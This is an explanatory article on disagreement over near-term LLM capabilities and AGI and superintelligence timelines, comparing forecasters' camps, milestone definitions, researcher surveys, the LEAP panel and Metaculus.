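# Disagreement over what large language models will soon do, and over when AGI and superintelligence will arrive

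## What is being forecast, and in what terms

A large language model (LLM) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system trained first to predict text and then to answer questions, reason and act. LLMs underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who follow these systems closely disagree about how much office work they will soon automate. They also disagree about when, if ever, LLMs will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of them. Published dates for AGI range from 2027 into the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they use "AGI" for different events.

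### How an LLM is made

Developers start with a very large collection of text and a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In the first stage, pre-training, the network assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a passage. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the fragment that actually follows and adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, so that the correct fragment would have received a slightly higher probability. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode a lot of information about grammar, facts, style and the structure of computer programs, because all of these help with prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

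A network at this point can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers train it further, partly on sample answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and an algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. One method rewards the answers that people prefer. Another uses tasks that a computer can check, such as solving a maths problem with a known answer or writing a program that passes a set of tests, so the model can practise repeatedly without anyone reading the results. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, connects this second method to the large gains in maths and coding. She contrasts those fields with an ordinary job, where feedback conflicts and there is more than one right way to do the work. The camps disagree about whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to work of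 that kind.

Developers can also have a model use more computation when it answers a question. A "reasoning" model does this by writing out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning steps answered "a sugar cube" and justified that answer for every line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, rejected the first two because the clues had little to do with how people use those objects, and chose the coffee bean.

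An agent is an LLM that uses tools to work through a task with many steps. Software gives the model a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The model plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans the next one. An agent's time horizon is how long a task it can finish, measured by the time a skilled human would need for the same task. Many forecasts start from this measure.

As of December 2026, AI does a noticeable share of the work of building its successors. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In office work, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*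 (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports that experienced workers judged the models of late 2025 successful at more than 70% of a large set of text-based tasks. Models have improved since. Reasoning systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025 and have since surpassed it. Abilities are still "jagged", though, and models fail where a person would not expect them to. *The future of AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that frontier models played the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times, showed no improvement with practice and scored far below expert humans.

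### Automating work and reaching AGI

Knowledge work is paid work that people do mainly by thinking and at a computer, such as programming, law, accounting or research. Researchers can use measurements to partly answer how much of it AI will automate in the next few years. Mertens and colleagues project that, if recent trends persist, LLMs will complete most text-based tasks with 88–97% success by 2030. The projection covers only text-based tasks that an LLM could address, and success means "minimally sufficient quality", which may be well short of what an expert would produce. It also describes what models will be able to do, and employers may be slow to hand the work over.

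The question of what large language models will soon do is separate from the question of when AI will match or surpass people at nearly everything. A person can be optimistic about either and doubtful about the other.

Scott Alexander expects superhuman AI to arrive before widespread automation. In *My AI Opinions*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He then estimates two delays, both starting when AGI arrives. The "diffusion gap" lasts until AI actually does half of knowledge work, and he gives it a 50% chance of being shorter than ten years. The "superhuman gap" lasts until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and he gives it a 50% chance of being shorter than four years.

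He gets ten years by halving the roughly 20 years the personal computer took to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being present in most jobs, because AI has so far spread faster than the PC. Regulation could lengthen that, and an AGI that can act as a company's whole IT department could shorten it. He bases the four years on chess and Go, where programs went from beating professionals to beating everybody within a few years. Both figures are one careful person's guesses, and the four-year estimate looks shakier because board games have clear winners and unlimited practice, which most fields lack.

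The opposite combination has defenders too. A reader commenting on *a medium scenario*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that LLMs are taking over people's jobs in real time but thinks much of that progress may be tangential to AGI. These views are compatible, because a lot of office work follows patterns that thousands of people have written down, and a system might do most of it without being able to learn an unfamiliar field from a few examples. The position is harder to hold under Alexander's definition, which counts enough ability at knowledge work as AGI.

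### The milestones

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse). Others use the term for something weaker or stronger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, largely replaced the term with narrower milestones, which its *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out in detail.

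The lowest of them is the automated coder. The AI Futures Project defined it in August 2026 as AI good enough that the leading AI company, if forced to give up either its human programmers or its use of AI for coding, would give up the programmers. This leaves open whether people would still add something to the AI's work. The group's earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder", was stricter. It had to match a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, each working 30 times faster and each present in 30 copies. Anyone comparing the group's dates across years has to allow for that change.

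A superhuman AI researcher passes the same kind of test for research as a whole. The company would choose it over a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI. This requires both coding ability and what the group calls research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results.

Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it can automate all white-collar work. For its model, the AI Futures Project turned this definition into a thought experiment in which an AI gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, in the present-day economy. The AI qualifies if it could then fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. There may be too few chips to automate all of these jobs at once, so the AI only has to be able to automate any tenth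 of them using half of the country's AI computing power. An AI could automate AI research and still not qualify, for instance because it handles images badly.

For superintelligence the group requires the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. It measures both gaps in standard deviations, a standard unit of spread within a population. Writing *s* for the number of standard deviations above the median:

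*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median)]

The median is set at zero, so the AI has to be three times as far above it as the best human is. If the best human at some task is four standard deviations above the median, a level about one person in 30,000 reaches, superintelligence at that task begins at twelve. No real population contains anyone that far above the median, so the definition relies on an imagined, unlimited sample of people, as if drawn from parallel Earths. This gives "much better than the best humans" a definite meaning, though nobody could run the comparison as an actual test.

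Surveys of AI researchers use another term. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Because it covers every task, this definition includes physical work, which top-expert-dominating AI leaves out. It also sets a condition on cost, which the 95% test does not.

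Small changes of wording can move a forecast by decades. The same survey asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116, against 2047 for every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. That is a misreading, since both questions include the instruction about feasibility. Some respondents may have misread the question in the same way; Grace and colleagues list this among several possible explanations and do not claim to know which is right. The abbreviation HLMI also varies in meaning. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it stands for "human-level machine intelligence", defined as better than humans at every *cognitive* task, which excludes physical tasks such as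 laundry and wiring.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* explains that the forecasting platform Metaculus has its own four-part definition of AGI, which includes general robotic abilities. Suppose a company builds an agent that outperforms the top experts in 95% of American remote jobs, within the computing limit above. In many of those jobs it costs more to run than the worker's salary, and it cannot control a robot.

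| Definition | Does this agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Yes; the test covers remote work and does not require the AI to undercut wages |
| AGI for Astral Codex Ten (90% of knowledge-work jobs) | Yes, as long as remote jobs are a fair sample of knowledge work |
| AGI for OpenAI | Arguable; it depends on how much of "economically valuable work" is physical |
| High-level machine intelligence, in the researcher survey | No, on both physical tasks and cost |
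| AGI on Metaculus | No, for lack of robotics |
| Superintelligence | Not on this evidence; it beats the experts, but by an unknown margin |

Conversely, 80,000 Hours points out that a model could meet the Metaculus definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because the definition doesn't require it to work independently over long periods or have new scientific ideas.

### Reading a forecast

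A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened, and other percentiles work the same way. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put his 10th percentile for the automated coder at mid-2027, his median at mid-2032 and his 90th percentile at 2085. Half of his probability falls in the few years before the median, and the rest is spread over decades. This shape is common because there is a limit to how fast progress can be, but it can stall for a very long time. Quoting only the 2032 median leaves out his 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and his 10% chance of a wait beyond 2085.

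The mode is the single most likely year, and in a lopsided distribution like this one it usually comes before the median. Alexander's most likely scenario has AGI in 2031, three years before his median. The same gap caused confusion over *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* disclosed that by the time the scenario came out in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median for the intelligence explosion (accelerating progress caused by AI improving AI) to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year. Alexander, who worked on the project, suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning it is faster than about four in five of the futures the team thought possible. Scenarios also tend towards early dates because an author who asks at each step what will most likely happen next leaves out the occasional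 long delay, even though at least one becomes likely over many steps.

Many forecasts are also conditional. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The overall chance is lower if a slowdown could prevent the milestone. For example, if a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by a given year without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%. The researcher survey used a looser condition, that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and applied it to the question about tasks but not the one about occupations. The AI Futures Project did not settle on its condition until August 2026. Before then, its supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical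 slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none.

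## What the optimistic, moderate and sceptical camps expect

People who publish forecasts about AI fall roughly into three camps. Optimists expect AI to match or beat the best human experts across cognitive work by about 2030. Moderates think that is possible, but put the middle of their forecasts in the 2030s or around 2040. Sceptics doubt that LLMs will reach that level, or that reaching it would change working life quickly. Several people fit in two camps, and some have changed camp in the past few months.

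"Optimistic" describes only how soon someone expects powerful AI, and many people who expect fast progress fear the outcome. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He wants the labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of a disastrous end if the labs go as fast as they can. Arvind Narayanan, whose expectations place him with the sceptics, is much more cheerful about what AI will do for people.

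### The optimistic camp

In the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. That means roughly even odds that a system able to do all office work will exist within about 13 months. Their main reason is METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that study. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers who work faster build better AI, which speeds them up again. She writes that if this acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Her conclusion depends on the assumption that it does compound, so it is a weaker claim than a 50% forecast for 2027.

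The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel joined the optimists only in autumn 2026. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. His main reason is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already does very well, where persistence and wide knowledge help and results are easy to check.

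*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel replies that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that it is "totally wrong" to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. He expects automated research to come first and to supply the missing abilities.

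The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is at the cautious edge of this camp. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that others now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

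The best-known dates from company leaders are older. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" quite likely within two to three years, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that covers AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that January that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Anthropic's latest statement, in its filing for a stock-market listing, is that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra explains that meeting the threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and she thinks Anthropic has already met it.

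### The moderate camp

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he discusses this with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that this will happen within three years, while Erdil gives 10–20% because he thinks the evidence so far does not justify high confidence. Erdil still expects large advances in 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and AI-controlled robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. An earlier interview with him and a colleague was titled "AGI is still 30 years away", so he too seems to have moved towards earlier dates.

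Karthik Tadepalli has moved the other way. He first published an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic, but later in November he drew back from that endorsement in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). He did so mainly because METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which is weak evidence of whether an automated researcher could master every other field. Progress in those fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. He finds this bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to join the debate.

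Scott Alexander also belongs with the moderates, because his median date for AGI is 2034 and he expects it to spread slowly through offices after that. On his figures, people would still do most office work three years from now.

In January 2026 the presenter of 80,000 Hours' podcast said he would be "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027, but that it would start to seem plausible around 2029 or 2030. He also explained why the chance of a breakthrough might fall after about 2032. AI companies have grown quickly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff that would have gone to other uses. If that growth continues, by 2032 they will already be using a huge fraction of the supply, and further growth will have to wait for new chip factories. Training a single model at the next scale might also cost $1 trillion or more, which investors may refuse to fund unless AI is visibly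 replacing human labour by then. He thinks AGI would almost certainly still come, but more slowly.

### The sceptical camp

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to the industrial revolution in scale and argue that its effects will arrive gradually. They reject the label "AI skeptics". In a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan argued that no milestone in a lab "will suddenly put us all out of work". He expects AI to amplify what people can do, and jobs to change radically over time. For the next few years, he advises building skills that complement AI. He thinks many in Silicon Valley are instead rushing to get rich because they expect AI to replace everyone soon.

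He defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI rapidly improving itself. He says he takes this possibility seriously but does not lose sleep over it. He and the AI Futures Project therefore disagree more about whether to plan around an intelligence explosion than about what one would do.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Yann LeCun are sceptics of another kind, who doubt that LLMs are the way to human-level AI. Both once thought that AI able to replicate a human worker was decades away, if it was coming at all. By 2025 both thought it was probably about ten years away, according to an article by the policy researcher Helen Toner that 80,000 Hours cites. Their date of about 2035 is earlier than Erdil's 2040, although the two dates are for different events. They would now be moderates on dates alone, but they count as sceptics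 because of their objections to LLMs.

According to the same podcast, some journalists and academics take a harsher sceptical view, that progress has more or less stopped and AI is basically useless at work. The presenter replied that Epoch AI's index of model ability had risen about twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Given the models released in 2026, very little evidence now supports this view.

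### The positions side by side

| Who, and when | Camp | Expectation | What the forecast refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Optimistic | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Superhuman AI researcher |
| The same | Optimistic | 35–65% before 2028 | AI able to automate all white-collar work |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Optimistic | One in three within a year, without a slowdown | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government |
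| Cotra, November 2026 | Optimistic | Within a year, if acceleration compounds | Superintelligence |
| Patel, November 2026 | Optimistic; moderate until this autumn | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | AI as good as the best experts in every field |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Optimistic | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |
| Dario Amodei, early 2025 | Optimistic | Quite likely by 2027 or 2028 | "Country of geniuses in a data centre" |
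| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), early 2025 | Optimistic to moderate | Probably 2028–2030 | AGI |
| 80,000 Hours' presenter, January 2026 | Moderate | Plausible from 2029 or 2030 | Fully automated AI research |
| Scott Alexander, June 2026 | Moderate | 50% by 2034 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Moderate | 50% by 2040 | Full automation |
| Tadepalli, November 2026 | Moderate | Unlikely by the end of 2027 | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which he calls superintelligence |
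| Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, 2025 | Sceptical | About 2035 | AI able to replicate a human worker |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, July 2026 | Sceptical | Gradual change, barring a break such as self-improving AI | Effects on work and the economy |

### How opinion swung from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, prompted many predictions in late 2024 that AGI would arrive soon. The models could do many things that the previous generation could not. People in the industry hoped that their skill at problems with checkable answers would carry over to messier work. They had some reason to hope so, because training models to follow instructions had carried over surprisingly well to almost everything users asked for. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis made their confident statements in these months, and the scenario *AI 2027* reached a very large audience the following spring.

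The mood reversed in the second half of 2025, mainly because gains in maths, logic and code did not carry over to other tasks as hoped. 80,000 Hours describes models that were much better in those areas but still could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told the presenter that this had lengthened his timelines, because it basically ruled out one plausible route to very rapid gains.

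The expense of running reasoning models was another reason for pessimism. More than two-thirds of their improvement seems to have come from letting them think for longer. Companies could increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but the world does not have enough chips to give every ordinary question ten or a hundred minutes. This argument has since weakened. In a February 2026 update to the episode, the presenter relayed Epoch AI's reply that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year.

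The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 was the public event most associated with this turn. Many commentators took it as proof that progress had stalled, although Epoch AI's index put the model right on the recent, faster trend. Forecasts changed less than the public mood, with the Metaculus date for AGI moving from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 in August and December 2030 by January 2026. The group's new model, released in December 2025, predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than its old one.

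Opinion turned again that winter, when Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, became popular well beyond professional programmers. A Google engineer reported that in one hour it had recreated a prototype of a system her team had spent a year exploring designs for. In early February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day. Each company said its model had been instrumental in creating itself. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the change by citing the impressiveness of Opus 4.6 and faster growth in the length of coding tasks that models can finish.

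At the time, 80,000 Hours could not tell whether the technology was improving faster or had simply become useful enough for people to adopt it widely. Timelines then held fairly steady for some months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

Two events in the autumn brought the sharpest change. In October an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel counts AI's rapid progress in mathematics among the main reasons he changed his mind. On 5 November METR published its report on Anthropic, after working inside the company for three months. The report addressed the question left open in February, because METR examined the pace of research rather than how many people were using the products. Lifland and colleagues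 write that even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's August forecasts had put the chance of so much AI-driven acceleration by November below 4%. They published their new dates five days after the report came out.

Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). That three-year change is larger than Metaculus's move toward later dates during 2025, though the two use different definitions. It also fits a longer pattern. Todd had concluded in October, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), that most forecasters of the previous 18 months, himself included, had underestimated AI progress.

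These many revisions, made within a few weeks of each other, are only partly independent. Most of the people involved were reacting to the same METR report, and METR redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. They also talk to each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's article before she published it, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write his. Mowshowitz thinks many of them had failed to take the companies' own statements seriously months earlier and were now correcting for it. Tadepalli thinks they are "updating too quickly".

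## Surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms

The people who moved their dates in November 2026 are a small circle who read one another's work. Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of people outside it, and most of their dates are later. In the big surveys of AI researchers and other experts, the year by which respondents see a 50% chance of AGI or something like it ranges from 2047 to 2116, depending on the question. On Metaculus, a website where anybody can enter a forecast, the equivalent date was 2033 in February 2026. All of these forecasts predate METR's report on Anthropic and the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

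### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who have published at top AI venues. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. It ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". As Todd points out, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open maths problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, but an AI did so in autumn 2026.

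The 2023 wave shows most clearly how much the wording of a question matters. Some respondents were asked about every *task*, which Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls "a very high bar", and others were asked about every *occupation*. The second wording produced later dates, which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports.

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
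| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 wave | 2060 | 2164 |

The 50% dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, down from 104 years in 2022, though they should nearly coincide. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task can also do every occupation. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, since some tasks aren't part of any job. At the 10% level the gap is only ten years, which suggests that the two groups differ mostly over how long it will take to automate the last, hardest jobs.

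Forecasts for a single job show the same inconsistency. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's work by 2043. Yet the forecast date for machines having an even chance of beating people at everything, including AI research, was only four years later, in 2047.

80,000 Hours offers two explanations for the gap of about seventy years between the dates for tasks and occupations. Respondents may imagine that people will go on working in jobs such as the priesthood even when machines could do them better, or they may not have thought very hard about the questions. The word "occupation" may also make respondents think of all the miscellaneous duties in a working life, while "task" suggests something self-contained. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue undisturbed, which would make the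 date for tasks earlier, but hardly by seventy years.

The answers don't show which date better reflects what researchers believe, so a fair summary has to give both. Most summaries give only 2047. AI Impacts' report on an earlier wave, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), also put the tasks date in its headline results, and acknowledged that it was "biasedly" leaving out the question about occupations.

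The very late dates also look like loose guesses. In the 2016 survey wave, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave full automation of labour a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. People tend to pick such round numbers when they mean "not for a very long time".

The 2047 figure depends on choices analysts made after collecting the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains the procedure. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. An analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combines all the curves into one. AI Impacts used gamma distributions, which are lopsided curves with two adjustable numbers and usually cannot pass through all three points exactly.

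A group's forecast also depends on how the analyst combines the individual curves. Suppose five respondents put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 60%, 55%, 52%, 10% and 5%. The middle answer is 52%, which puts the group's 50% date before 2040. The average is about 36%, which puts it later. Neither method is wrong, but the average is affected more by answers far from the centre, while the middle answer describes a typical respondent.

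These problems matter less for changes over time, because AI Impacts kept its questions nearly identical. The tasks date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to about 2060. It then became 13 years earlier in a single survey wave, after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers evidently had not foreseen the success of LLMs any better than the public had.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about methods instead of dates. In its panel's March 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. This is good evidence that doubts about LLMs were common among researchers at the time, but only weak evidence that they expected a long wait, because someone can believe that current methods will fall short and that better ones will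 arrive soon. Patel, an optimist, holds a similar view. It is also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach. Reasoning models had been public for only about six months, and some respondents may have taken scaling to mean only a bigger pre-training stage.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about every month. Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, the Institute can track how individuals change their minds, which AI Impacts cannot do with a fresh sample each time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. It also includes answers from 58 superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,022 members of the public.

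The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The forecasts come from Wave 8 of the Institute's survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, judged against human performance in 2025. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

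Those dates come with a condition that is easy to lose. Panellists first gave the probability that AGI will exist before 2100, and the median was 80% in both groups. They then said when it would arrive *if* it does arrive before 2100. The expert figures were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get the overall chance, one multiplies:

P(AGI by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

By the same calculation, the overall chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Still, saying that experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 makes the panel sound several years more optimistic than it was.

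Some features of the definition push the date back. The test covers every non-physical occupation, so one difficult profession can delay the date. A system that a company kept for its own use would not count. Panellists also had to forecast whether more than half of LEAP's members would agree that AGI exists, and experts might take years to agree about a system that already met the criteria.

The Institute uses votes like this so that it can score the answers later. LEAP's first results included a statement, based on an earlier vote question, that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that panellists had never given such a probability. The Institute had asked them what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened.

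A hypothetical panellist might think rapid progress has a 30% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does, and 5% if it doesn't. Her single best guess for the vote is 5%, since slower progress is more likely. If she averages over both possibilities, she gets 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 31%. Both answers fit a reasonable reading of the question, but only the second is close to her 30%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that respondents may well have misread such a long question. The Institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. The AGI question in Wave 8 is better because it asks for a probability directly, though it is still the probability of a vote.

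LEAP is more informative about how far experts disagree. The panel was set up to map the full range of views among experts and the public, according to its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). A Wave 2 question asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a quarter of the experts put this at about 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. They had similar access to the evidence but still disagreed this much a year before the event happened.

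Over nine months, panellists slightly raised their expectations of AI's impact. The Institute asked them in summer 2025 and again in Wave 8 to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%. In Wave 8, experts gave an average probability of 11% to level 10, which Silver reserves for events like the rise of humans.

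Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the next wave, which turned to catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on new models.

### LEAP beside Metaculus

Metaculus combines the forecasts of its users, who can revise them at any time. Its AGI question has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts. To count as AGI, a single system must pass a long adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, answer exam questions across many subjects and solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews.

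| | LEAP experts | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast | April–May 2026 | February 2026 |
| Who answers | A standing panel of computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers | Whoever chooses to take part |
| 25% chance by | 2039, if AGI comes before 2100; about 2042 overall | 2029 |
| 50% chance by | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100; late 2050s overall | 2033 |
| Office work | Must beat strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | Exams and short tests only |
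| Robotics | Not required | Required |
| Running cost | At most five times human labour | No limit |

The published medians are 17 years apart. Without LEAP's condition, the difference is more like 24 years.

Timing explains none of this, because LEAP's members answered two or three months after the date of the Metaculus figure, when forecasters were moving towards earlier dates. Over longer periods, timing matters a great deal. The Metaculus median was 50 years away in 2020 and fell to about five years away by early 2025 before rising again.

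LEAP's definition leaves out robotics, which ought to make its AGI come sooner, but it also requires reliable performance across entire professions, which Metaculus's does not. The definitions alone don't show how many years these differences add or subtract. The AI Impacts surveys show that a change of wording can move forecasts by 69 years, but a 2022 tournament suggests that the effect can be very small. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 on Metaculus's definition. They also forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives their median probabilities as 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. Having a named person decide instead of a checklist changed the forecast by a few years at most.

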